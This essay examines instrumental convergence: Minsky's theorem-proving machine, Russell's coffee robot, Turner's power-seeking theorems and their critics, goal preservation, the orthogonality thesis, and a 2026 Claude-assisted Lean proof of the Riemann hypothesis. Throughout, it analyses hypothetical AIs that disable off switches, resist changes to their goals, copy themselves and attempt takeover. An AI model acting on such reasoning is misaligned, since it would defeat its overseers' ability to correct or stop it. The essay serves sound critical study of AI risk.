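Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through possible proofs faster. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Few requests seem more harmless. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites a standard AI textbook for the example. Bostrom later told a version in which the machine turns the whole solar system into computers, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

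Omohundro gave a similar example in 2008. He argued that a robot built to play chess would resist its owners' attempts to switch it off, unless they designed it very carefully. It can't win games while it is off, so if winning is its only goal, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. He also expected it to break into other computers, copy itself and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety.

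Ordinary chess programs do none of this, although the best of them easily beat any human. They represent only the pieces and the board, so they can't consider a plan for protecting their power cable. Omohundro's conclusion therefore doesn't follow from skill at chess alone, and he and Minsky must be assuming something more.

### The argument, one step at a time

The argument applies to a machine that has a goal with no term for side effects, a model of the world that includes itself, and a way to search over plans. Suppose such a machine has a 60 per cent chance of proving the hypothesis on the computers its owners provide, and would have a 99 per cent chance if it turned the Earth into computers.

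The argument applies only if the goal is a final goal that governs everything the machine does, and if more computing makes success more likely. A system that works on the problem when someone asks, and stops when they tell it to, doesn't meet the first condition. Drexler thinks AI systems can be very capable and still work this way.

The machine's model of the world has to include the machine itself. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of finding a proof if left running, but there is a one in ten chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. Its chance of success is then 0.9 × 60, or 54 per cent, and disabling the switch would raise this to 60. A machine can only work this out if its model shows the search for a proof happening on a particular computer and ending when that computer stops. Neither AIXI nor a chess program has such a model.

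The machine's search has to include plans that have nothing to do with mathematics, such as taking over power stations, and the machine has to be able to carry them out. Suppose people would defeat an attempted takeover half the time and then switch the machine off for good. Attempting one would give it about a 50 per cent chance of finding a proof (0.5 × 99), less than the 54 per cent it would have otherwise, so it would keep working on the mathematics. If it became strong enough to succeed nine times in ten, its chance would rise to 89 per cent, and it would attempt a takeover. Good behaviour from a weak machine is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger machine with the same goal would behave.

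Finally, the argument assumes that the designers left out a penalty for damage, set it too low, or measured damage in a way that missed most of it. A penalty of 50 points for destroying the Earth would lower the takeover's score to 39, and the machine would leave the Earth alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares express part of this argument mathematically. They divide the universe into regions and call an agent indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its score. The proving machine would be indifferent to every city on Earth. They also define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that returns more resources than it uses, such as building solar panels that eventually collect more energy than it took to make them.

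Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent can add a cheap lunch in a region it is indifferent to without lowering its score, as long as the cheap lunch uses only resources the agent wasn't using elsewhere. This holds because extra resources give the agent more options and take none away. The two authors accept that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

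But an agent has a particular reason to act only if its best possible plan needs the extra resources. Otherwise, it would score equally well without them. The definition of a cheap lunch also excludes the most disputed part of the story, in which people in the region fight back. If they permanently destroy the agent's machinery, the plan no longer recovers the resources it uses, and the theorem doesn't apply.

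The model is more useful as a reply to people who hope that an AI would rather trade with us than rob us. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention Mark Waser, who argued in 2008 that highly intelligent systems will tend to become ethical. One reason to think so is that cooperation is useful for almost any goal. The agent in the model cooperates, but only while cooperation gets it more than force would. Unlike the people in Thorstad's bank robbery example, it has no other values to stop it from using force.

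### Is the danger in the plans or in the planner?

Some people think the argument doesn't need to discuss what the machine cares about. In 2023, Bensinger imagined choosing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as a fast computer emulation of a human brain. Shorter plans would be more likely to come up. Bensinger thinks that carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone, because plans powerful enough to succeed at such a task tend to be dangerous even when they don't come from a mind that hates people.

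*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* tells a related story about a language model. The model has no wants and no memory from one answer to the next, and it can think coherently for only about ten seconds at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it replies with a short program. The program prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs whatever code it returns.

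The owner in the story reads the program and doesn't run it. If they had, it might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. Or one copy of the model might have noticed that the copies were badly coordinated and written a better version of the program. Later copies could have added error recovery and a shared record of results. The result would be a large system that relentlessly pursued paperclips, although the model inside it was no cleverer than before and still had no goals of its own. The model suggested the program because it had been trained to give good answers, and building an agent is a good way to get a lot of paperclips.

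The story shows convincingly that a system without goals can produce a system that has them. Developers who have established that a model has no goals would still need to examine what happens when someone acts on its answers. But the disaster also requires an owner who runs code without controlling what it can access. The model does not try to persuade the owner to run the code, which makes it different from a machine that has its own goal and can plan how to get past people who try to stop it.

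Alex Turner, an AI researcher who wrote his doctoral thesis on instrumental convergence, thinks the danger depends partly on how a system chooses among plans. If 990 of the 1,000 plans that would accomplish some task would also kill people, a system that picked one at random would pick a deadly plan 99 per cent of the time. A system that rejected every deadly plan would choose one of the other ten, or report that it had failed if it couldn't find one.

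Any claim about what "most plans" would do therefore depends on how likely the AI is to choose each plan. Turner calls this a claim about the AI's psychology, meaning anything that affects how it decides what to do. Bensinger makes an assumption of this kind when he supposes that a plan is chosen at random, with shorter plans more likely to be picked.

Turner also thinks people confuse instrumental convergence, a claim about most goals, with the claim that most plans for achieving one particular hard goal are dangerous. Minsky's example is about a single goal, so it better illustrates the claim about plans, though people usually cite it for instrumental convergence.

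The world determines how much an AI gives up by sticking to safe plans, but whether it accepts that loss depends on the machine. If nobody could prove the hypothesis without using up the Earth, a safe machine would have to fail. If ordinary computers could find a proof, a safe machine would give up very little. Turner doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be safe, and he allows that training a system very hard for success might make it choose a dangerous plan because there are so many dangerous plans.

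Turner seems right about this. His objection is close to Thorstad's distinction between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, because we can't infer which plans a system will choose just from knowing which plans would work. Bensinger's argument is still a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI would have to be malicious to be dangerous.

### Does anyone have to build in a survival drive?

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. They said that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, and that machines won't have one unless somebody builds it in. Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook that includes Minsky's example, disagreed in the Facebook discussion that followed.

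Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. If the chance of being switched off is 1 in 100 and nothing else can go wrong, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99% to 100%, so it presses the button. It does this without any survival instinct or hatred of people, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

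Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, asked LeCun how he would answer this. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He thought it would be extremely stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and said designers could add new terms to the goal when they noticed bad behaviour. If all else failed, people could build a second machine specifically to stop the first. Russell answered that LeCun was changing the problem. As Russell had set it up, disabling the person was the best solution.

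Russell was right that nobody has to build in a drive to survive. But LeCun's safeguards would also work in this example, because any penalty greater than 0.01 for disabling the person would stop the robot from doing it.

It is less clear how well such penalties would work elsewhere. The penalty has to be larger than what the robot would gain, so if the person were going to switch it off half the time, the penalty would have to exceed 0.5. The designers also have to think of everything the robot might do. If they penalise only interfering with the button, the robot could lock the person out of the kitchen.

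LeCun suggests that designers could add terms later, but a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has the same reason to prevent changes to that goal as to prevent people from switching it off. It might fetch less coffee afterwards.

### Must a rational machine keep its goal?

Bostrom and Omohundro both expect any capable agent to protect its final goals in this way. The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler accept that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, but they deny that an agent would be irrational to give the goal up.

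In a slightly simplified version of an example from Southan and his colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a certain button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. The next day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she leaves it half painted. Southan and his colleagues conclude that there was never a time when she failed to pursue a goal she had. They call this the timing problem for the claim that rational agents must preserve their goals.

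The obvious objection is that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because at that moment she still wanted a blue wall and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it. Southan and his colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that abandoning a goal can make Marian fail to achieve it only after she has abandoned it, and by then it is no longer her goal.

Critics respond that an agent is irrational about means if it doesn't do something it knows is necessary for its goal, even if it hasn't failed yet. This reply is convincing. Someone who wants to catch an early train and knows they need an alarm, but doesn't set one, makes the mistake in the evening, even though they don't miss the train until the morning.

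Other critics treat the disagreement as one about how an agent evaluates the future. Imagine a machine that makes ten paperclips a day. Overnight it can let its goal change to baking cakes, and it would then bake ten cakes tomorrow. The machine could score its two options in either of two ways:

| How the machine scores the future | Keep the paperclip goal | Change to the cake goal |
|---|---|---|
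| Both days by today's goal | 20 | 10 |
| Each day by the goal it has that day | 20 | 20 |

A machine that judges every future day by today's goal has a clear reason to protect that goal. If it instead judges each day by the goal it has that day, it has no such reason, and it would prefer to switch from making paperclips to making cakes if cakes were easier to make. If it could rewrite itself freely, it might give itself a goal so easy that it was always satisfied.

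Whether a machine resists correction therefore depends on which of these methods it uses, if it uses either. One critic expects developers to build machines that use the first, because people are roughly like that, current AI systems seem a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for making very useful systems that work differently. Southan found this plausible but correctly pointed out that it relies on more assumptions than Bostrom's argument, which is supposed to apply even to an AI unlike anything we know. The claim that machines will protect their goals is stronger as a prediction about what developers will build than as a rule about rationality.

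The timing problem also doesn't affect the rest of Minsky's story. A machine that has no special reason to keep its goal, but happens to keep it, still has a reason to stay switched on and gather computers.

### What happened when AI proved the hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is about 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge didn't publish an ordinary paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026).

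In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge says that he set the direction, which was to combine two ideas that had worked together in a much simpler setting, and found the right place to apply them. He says Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. His timeline of advances runs from 6 October, with a result from OpenAI, to 16 November. Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine report describing months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. So the machine was not simply given the problem and left alone.

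According to Binder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), Alpöge used internal Claude models, so Anthropic presumably supplied the computing. He didn't disclose how much he used. The blogger Grey Enlightenment complained about this on the day of the announcement, in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), and guessed that Alpöge used at least 1,000 times what the blogger had used on a smaller problem with one ordinary subscription each to Claude and ChatGPT.

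Binder has estimated the computing cost of solving other problems, though he calls his figures highly uncertain because AI companies rarely release the relevant data. For nine open problems that AI has solved, he puts the average at about $110. His estimate for the Navier–Stokes problem, which like the Riemann hypothesis carried a million-dollar prize, is about $2.7 million. Even if proving the Riemann hypothesis cost a hundred times as much as Navier–Stokes, the total would be a small fraction of what large technology companies spend on data centres in a year.

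A machine has much less reason to seize more computers if it can probably succeed with what it has, even if Minsky is right that they would make a proof easier to find. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of success on the owners' computers were 98 per cent instead of 60, and nobody was likely to switch the machine off. A takeover that worked nine times in ten would give it only an 89 per cent chance of success, so it would do better to keep working on the owners' computers.

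An earlier failure is in some ways closer to Minsky's story. In August 2026, Anthropic described asking Claude to prove the hypothesis itself. Claude couldn't, but it produced a new result on a related problem, offered to write up its findings as a paper, and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reports that the model was an unreleased research version.

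A machine that cared only about the proof would have had plenty to gain from more computers at that point. Claude treated the request more like an assignment, which it could finish by reporting what it had found. This is some evidence against the idea that any system given a hard goal will adopt it as a final goal. It is weak evidence about a more powerful system, because a machine that cared only about the proof but expected people to stop a takeover would also have reported its partial results.

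The successful proof is better evidence about AI's ability. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky, who says that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. He points out that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected the proof in 2035.

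The other possibility, according to Williams, is that this kind of intelligence doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. An AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Lean can check whether each step of a proof is valid, but no program can check in the same way whether a plan to deceive the staff of a power station will work. Minsky's machine would have to be good at both mathematics and planning of this kind.

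So the danger in his story depends on intelligence in Legg and Hutter's broad sense. A system that could only prove theorems would be as narrow as Deep Blue, and couldn't work out how to take over anything. Claude's abilities are much broader than Deep Blue's, but the proof doesn't show how well Claude could outwit people.

It also matters when the machine would consider its task finished. Mathematicians were satisfied quickly. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported on the day of the announcement that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the next day an independently written program checked 1,484,729 statements and also found no errors.

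If the goal is to produce a proof that passes checks like these, LeCun's point about the coffee applies, and the machine has no use for more computers afterwards. But if the goal is to be as certain as possible that the proof is correct, the machine can always run another check, for example in case several checking programs share the same bug. Like the AI that vaporised the coin and kept checking that it was gone, it could always use another computer. Alpöge was directing the work and could stop when the proof was done, so Claude never had both an open-ended goal like this and the freedom to pursue it.

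## A small maze with an off switch: what the power-seeking theorems prove

Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, and Minsky's story covers only one. Nobody can list every goal a real machine might have, but we can count the possible goals in a small enough maze.

A robot stands at the entrance to a small maze. If it turns left, it reaches an off switch and stays off for ever. If it turns right, it reaches a junction with doors to three rooms, A, B and C, and it can never leave the room it chooses. A reward function gives each of these four end states a number, which the robot collects at every step it spends there. The robot is patient, so its choice depends only on the rewards of the end states.

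Suppose we assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 at random to being off and to the three rooms. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to do this. In six of them, being off has the highest reward and the robot turns left. In the other 18, one of the rooms has the highest reward and the robot turns right. So three quarters of the reward functions lead the robot to avoid the off switch, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. With 99 rooms, being off would be one of 100 outcomes, and the share would rise to 99 per cent.

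Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) turn this kind of counting into a general theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. An agent's policy is optimal if no other policy yields more reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, optimal policies avoid shutdown for most reward functions. They wanted to clarify whether people with worries like Minsky's are only projecting human instincts onto machines, as LeCun and Zador had suggested. The theorem is a good answer to that suggestion because the robot in the maze has no instincts.

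### Swapping rewards, and what "power" means

The proof works by swapping rewards. One reward function that favours the off switch gives 4 for being off, 3 for room A, 2 for B and 1 for C. If we swap the reward for being off with the reward for any one of the rooms, the robot turns right. Each of the six reward functions that favour the off switch therefore has three partners that favour turning right, and no two of the six share a partner, which accounts for all 18.

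Turner and colleagues apply this to any reward function by counting how many of the possible rearrangements of its rewards favour each direction. If the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, the theorem guarantees only that at least as many rearrangements favour going right as going left. In the maze, three times as many favour going right, because any of the three rooms can stand in for the off switch.

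The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man. When a ghost catches the player, the game stops in a single final state, but a player who stays alive can reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost for now, even though most of them are unrelated to the game's usual score.

By "power", Turner and colleagues mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure the power of a position like this:

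power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best total reward from here on − reward for being here now)

The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives one step later counts for γ times as much. The formula subtracts the current reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction at the front converts a total into an amount per step.

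If the rewards in the maze are random numbers between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, which is the average of one random number. At the junction, the robot can choose the best of three, which averages 3/4. With 99 rooms, the junction's power would be 99/100.

Seeking power in this sense can be harmless. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase straight away, because it couldn't then choose to leave the vase intact. Optimal agents also do not seek power by definition. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can move to a position with power 3/4 or one with power 2/3, and for two thirds of random reward functions it does better to choose the less powerful one, because the other is a detour. In the same way, a driver who knows their destination takes the direct road, even if another road passes through a bigger junction.

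### What the proof needs

The result about shutdown depends on patience. A robot that cares only about its next step would compare the reward for being off with the reward for standing at the junction, and would be equally likely to prefer either. If all the rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the share of reward functions that favour turning right is:

share = (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × n/(n + 1)

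Here n is the number of rooms. The junction contributes the first term, and the best room contributes the second.

| Discount factor γ | Three rooms | 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the next step matters) | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| Approaching 1 (fully patient) | 75% | 99% |

The theorem also assumes a finite number of states and an agent that always knows which state it is in and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can't see everything in most real tasks, and that trained systems are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but say they haven't proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

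The result also depends on the rewards attaching to states, such as being in room A. Suppose turning left disconnects the robot from the rest of the world but leaves it able to press three coloured buttons, which no longer do anything. If its reward depends only on which buttons it presses, it has no reason to prefer either direction.

Now suppose the robot presses one of three buttons, ten times, after its turn, and every complete history of turns and presses has its own random reward. Each side has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, histories, so half of the reward functions favour turning left. But if the robot can't press anything after turning left, that side has only one history, and all but 1 in 59,050 reward functions favour turning right. So when rewards attach to whole histories, the tendency to avoid shutdown can disappear or become almost universal, depending on what we assume the agent can still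 do after shutdown.

One reply is that most goals about whole histories are bizarre. Hardly anyone would build a machine whose goal was to press red, red, green and then blue for its own sake. Developers want machines that deliver coffee or prove theorems, and these goals depend on how things turn out. This seems right, but it changes the argument from one about most possible goals to one about the goals developers are likely to give their systems.

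### What random desires favour

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a superintelligent agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires. He assigns an independent random value to each possible outcome and assumes the agent chooses the option with the highest expected value. When the agent compares just two courses of action, it is equally likely to prefer either. But he finds that random desires make some kinds of choice more likely than others.

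One bias is towards leaving less to chance. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, have outcome B for certain, or flip a coin between C and D. If the values it places on the outcomes follow a bell curve, the agent chooses the coin flip about 30 per cent of the time and each of the certain outcomes about 35 per cent. The value of the coin flip is the average of two values, so it is less likely to be extremely high. It is also less likely to be extremely low, but that doesn't make the agent more likely to choose it.

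Another bias is towards preserving desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and later choose between A and B, or change them so that it will choose A. The three possible results are keeping its desires and getting A, keeping them and getting B, and changing them and getting A. Each is equally likely to be the one it values most, so it keeps its desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, would challenge this step, which assumes that the agent judges the future by its current desires.

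Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that lead to more choices later, as in the maze, but this is different from a bias towards survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game with the agent alive, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible futures, so an agent with random desires will probably play at least once.

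He doesn't find a general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, such as better technology, better cognition and more resources. An agent that improves its own cognition might even leave more to chance, because it can't be sure what it will choose once it is cleverer.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the values are independent. Suppose an agent has ten steps to move a dial that starts at 0, and each step moves it up or down by one or leaves it in place. The agent can instead spend its first step on a better tool, after which each of the other nine steps moves the dial up or down by ten or leaves it in place. It can reach 21 settings without the tool (the whole numbers from −10 to 10) and 19 with it (the multiples of ten from −90 to 90).

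Of the 37 reachable settings, 16 can be reached only with the tool, 18 only without it, and three either way. If every setting has its own unrelated value, the best one is therefore slightly more likely to require going without the tool than using it. But if the agent wants the dial as close as possible to some target between −100 and 100, the tool gets it closer for 170 of the 201 possible targets, or about 85 per cent.

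Most goals people care about are more like the second kind. Someone who wants a million pounds would usually be nearly as happy with £999,000, so a tool that can get close to almost any outcome is useful to them. Gallow is right that random desires alone don't support most of Bostrom's list, but desires that treat similar outcomes similarly are still very general and could support more of it.

### Options that cannot be ranked by power

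In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for a definition of power that applies beyond mazes and rewards. His basic idea is that an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes, or of probabilities for those outcomes. He proves that if one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra options expand what the agent can do in every direction, it will almost certainly choose that position, and may give something up or take a risk to get it.

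This gives some support to the idea that survival is an instrumental goal. A living agent could usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, so being alive normally gives it more power than being dead. Gallow's roulette example is compatible with this. The agent risks death by playing because surviving a round gives it more options than the safe choice does.

But most real choices involve trade-offs. Suppose a lottery decides which of the maze's four end states the robot gets, and the robot can have one of two keys. A red key lets it rule out one end state and leaves the other three equally likely. A blue key lets it make one end state three times as likely as each of the others, so that state has a chance of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The robot's chances of getting what it wants are:

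| Goal | With the red key | With the blue key |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one end state; the other three are equally good | 100% | 83% |
| Reach one end state; the other three are equally bad | 33% | 50% |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the worst outcomes, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the best. Tarsney generalises this example to prove that, unless we know something about an agent's goals, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position it will probably choose.

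The difficulty disappears near absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. A master key that let the robot choose its end state would be at least as good as either coloured key for every goal. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts most about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, and much less about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and can mean giving up other things they want, such as a quiet life.

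More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for another. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all willing to accept any toppings one of them suggests, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't defer, one person usually has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it.

### From an off switch to the loss of human control

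A tendency to keep options open is much weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, in which agents seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that agents would do this.

The theorem doesn't explain why an AI would want to take over, though it might help explain why people couldn't simply switch off an AI that was already trying to. Turner and colleagues suggest that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but they call this a conjecture. Thorstad points out that an agent can seek power in their sense because it wants to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

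He also proposes replacing the off switch with Dreamland, a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states and the maze has three rooms, 100 of the 103 possible favourite states are in Dreamland, so about 97 per cent of reward functions favour turning left into it. If this counting is a good guide to what AIs will do, we could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland, which seems too easy.

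A natural reply is that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, and would value Dreamland about as much as being off. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but he notes that accepting it means giving up on counting states. If a hundred states can deserve no more weight than one, we can't conclude much from the fact that being off is a single state.

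This objection is serious because the figure of three quarters depends on our describing being off as one state and the rooms as three, and the robot may not divide things up as we do. A defender could answer that most goals worth worrying about concern the outside world, which the robot can affect when it is active but not when it is in Dreamland. But that is a substantial assumption about the robot's goals, and the theorem was supposed to need very few such assumptions.

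Thorstad's third objection is that rearranging an agent's values tells us little about the agent. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. Swapping the values he gives those two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as possible outcomes creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime. He thinks the same could be true of a superintelligent agent that had learned morality from reasonably good training.

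Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice, because designers usually try to choose good reward functions, but they warn that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Both sides therefore agree that the vote doesn't give real probabilities. The theorem doesn't establish how reliably training produces the goals that designers want.

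The best defence of the theorems is that a bias towards seeking power can matter even if it falls short of certainty. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Smaller chances could also add up across many systems. If each of 100 systems independently had a 1 per cent chance of attempting a takeover, the chance that at least one would try would be about 63 per cent.

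This is a good reply to Gallow, who emphasises that making something more likely doesn't make it likely. It is less effective against Thorstad, because it shows why a 1 per cent chance would matter but gives no reason to believe the chance is 1 per cent rather than one in a billion. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals. He thinks it would be most useful to work out how often an agent would seek power when it would probably fail and failure would leave it worse off. Working that out requires assumptions about the agent's goals that nobody has yet justified.

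### Optimal behaviour and understanding

Turner has since criticised his own approach. In an online discussion of the theorems, another participant told him it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. An optimal policy for human reproduction, for example, would probably have babies born already knowing huge amounts, which doesn't help predict what people do. Turner disagreed, arguing that researchers should understand the simplest case before realistic ones. He later added a note saying that the other participant had been right, and that ignoring the point was a serious error that had made his work much less useful.

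The main difficulty is that a trained system may not pursue the reward its developers used to train it. It might do well in training by learning a rule such as "don't interfere with people", and follow that rule even when breaking it would earn more reward. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that have their own goals and plan how to achieve them. That makes the theorems relevant to a machine like Minsky's, but they can't show whether training will produce one.

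In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli extend the reasoning beyond optimal behaviour to systems they call retargetable, which roughly means that changing a system's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes. They consider decision-makers that learn and ones that choose at random, among others. In the maze, a robot that ignored its rewards and picked one of the four end states at random, with equal probability, would also turn right three times out of four.

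So a tendency to avoid the off switch is very poor evidence of intelligence. An agent could even get a perfect record in the maze without understanding anything, because an optimal policy could be just a list of the right action for every situation. Somebody else could have worked out the list, or it could be right by accident. An agent following it might never learn anything, so it could fail Chollet's test completely.

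The definition of power also doesn't depend on what an agent knows. Turner and colleagues admit that this can give odd results, since some policy always picks the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that a person has the power to win. They suggest measuring power by the best policy the agent knows about. By that measure, a robot that has found only room A has one alternative to being off, and avoids the switch for half of the reward functions. The share rises to two thirds when it discovers room B, and to three quarters with room C. A robot that explores and learns quickly will reach that point sooner, and in a maze with 99 rooms it has much more to discover.

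## The paperclip maximiser: clever enough to take over, unable to question its goal?

Suppose a company builds an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and the AI becomes far more capable than any human. It then turns the world, including the people, into paperclips. This thought experiment, which Bostrom made famous, is the standard example of how a carelessly built AI could destroy humanity.

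The paperclip maximiser resembles Minsky's theorem-proving machine, except that its task has no natural end, because it can always make another paperclip. It seems both brilliant and stupid, because it can outwit everyone on Earth but never decides that the world has enough paperclips. People disagree about whether such a machine could exist and whether it would be intelligent.

### Can any mind have any goal?

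The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point represents a possible agent. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

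The thesis goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella only if they also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could know everything about human suffering and do nothing about it, because suffering doesn't affect anything it wants.

Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs motivate people by themselves. A machine might still have a desire that outweighs those beliefs, or be extremely clever without ever forming them. It might also work so differently from us that it has nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

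Bostrom also limits the thesis to skill at finding means. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain normally, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be excellent at planning.

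The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people exaggerate the chance of a hostile AI by treating what is possible as likely. Bostrom says the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a machine whatever goal we choose. But he also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, than one with human-like values. This is less obvious now that many of the most capable AIs are language models, which learn from human writing and pick up human attitudes from it.

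### One word with two meanings

Müller and Cannon think the usual argument for AI risk is mistaken even if both of its premises are true in some sense. As they reconstruct it, the argument assumes that people could build a superintelligent AI and would lose control of it, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It concludes that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. Their objection goes roughly like this:

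1. An AI could escape human control only if it had general intelligence, meaning the kind people have, but more of it.
2. An agent with general intelligence can reflect on its goals and revise them, so we can't assume that it could have just any goal.
3. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, which only finds good means to a given goal.
4. So the two premises are both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each, and in that case the conclusion doesn't follow.

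The mistake would be like arguing that feathers are light, that nothing light is dark, and that there are therefore no dark feathers. Müller and Cannon try using a single meaning throughout, and find a problem either way:

| Meaning of "intelligence" | Would a superintelligent AI escape control? | Could it have any goal? |
|---|---|---|
| General | Yes | Doubtful, because it could revise its goal |
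| Instrumental | Doubtful, because it might never look beyond its task | Yes |

Müller and Cannon explain the doubt about control with game-playing programs, which are already superhuman but threaten nobody. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to step outside the game and notice, for example, that it could win by killing its opponents. They think this ability to reconsider what is relevant to a problem belongs to general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a young child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

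They then imagine a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also realise that it is better to keep promises than to break them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to say that the program would have the first kind of thought but not the second.

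But the general in their example gives up a battle to help win the war, without ever questioning the war itself, which is ordinary reasoning about means. The adult who lets the child win is a better example, but the adult presumably cared about the child's happiness before the game began. Neither acquires a new final goal by looking at the wider situation. A machine could therefore think about the whole world, as a takeover requires, and still think about it only as a source of paperclips.

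### Understanding a moral argument without being moved by it

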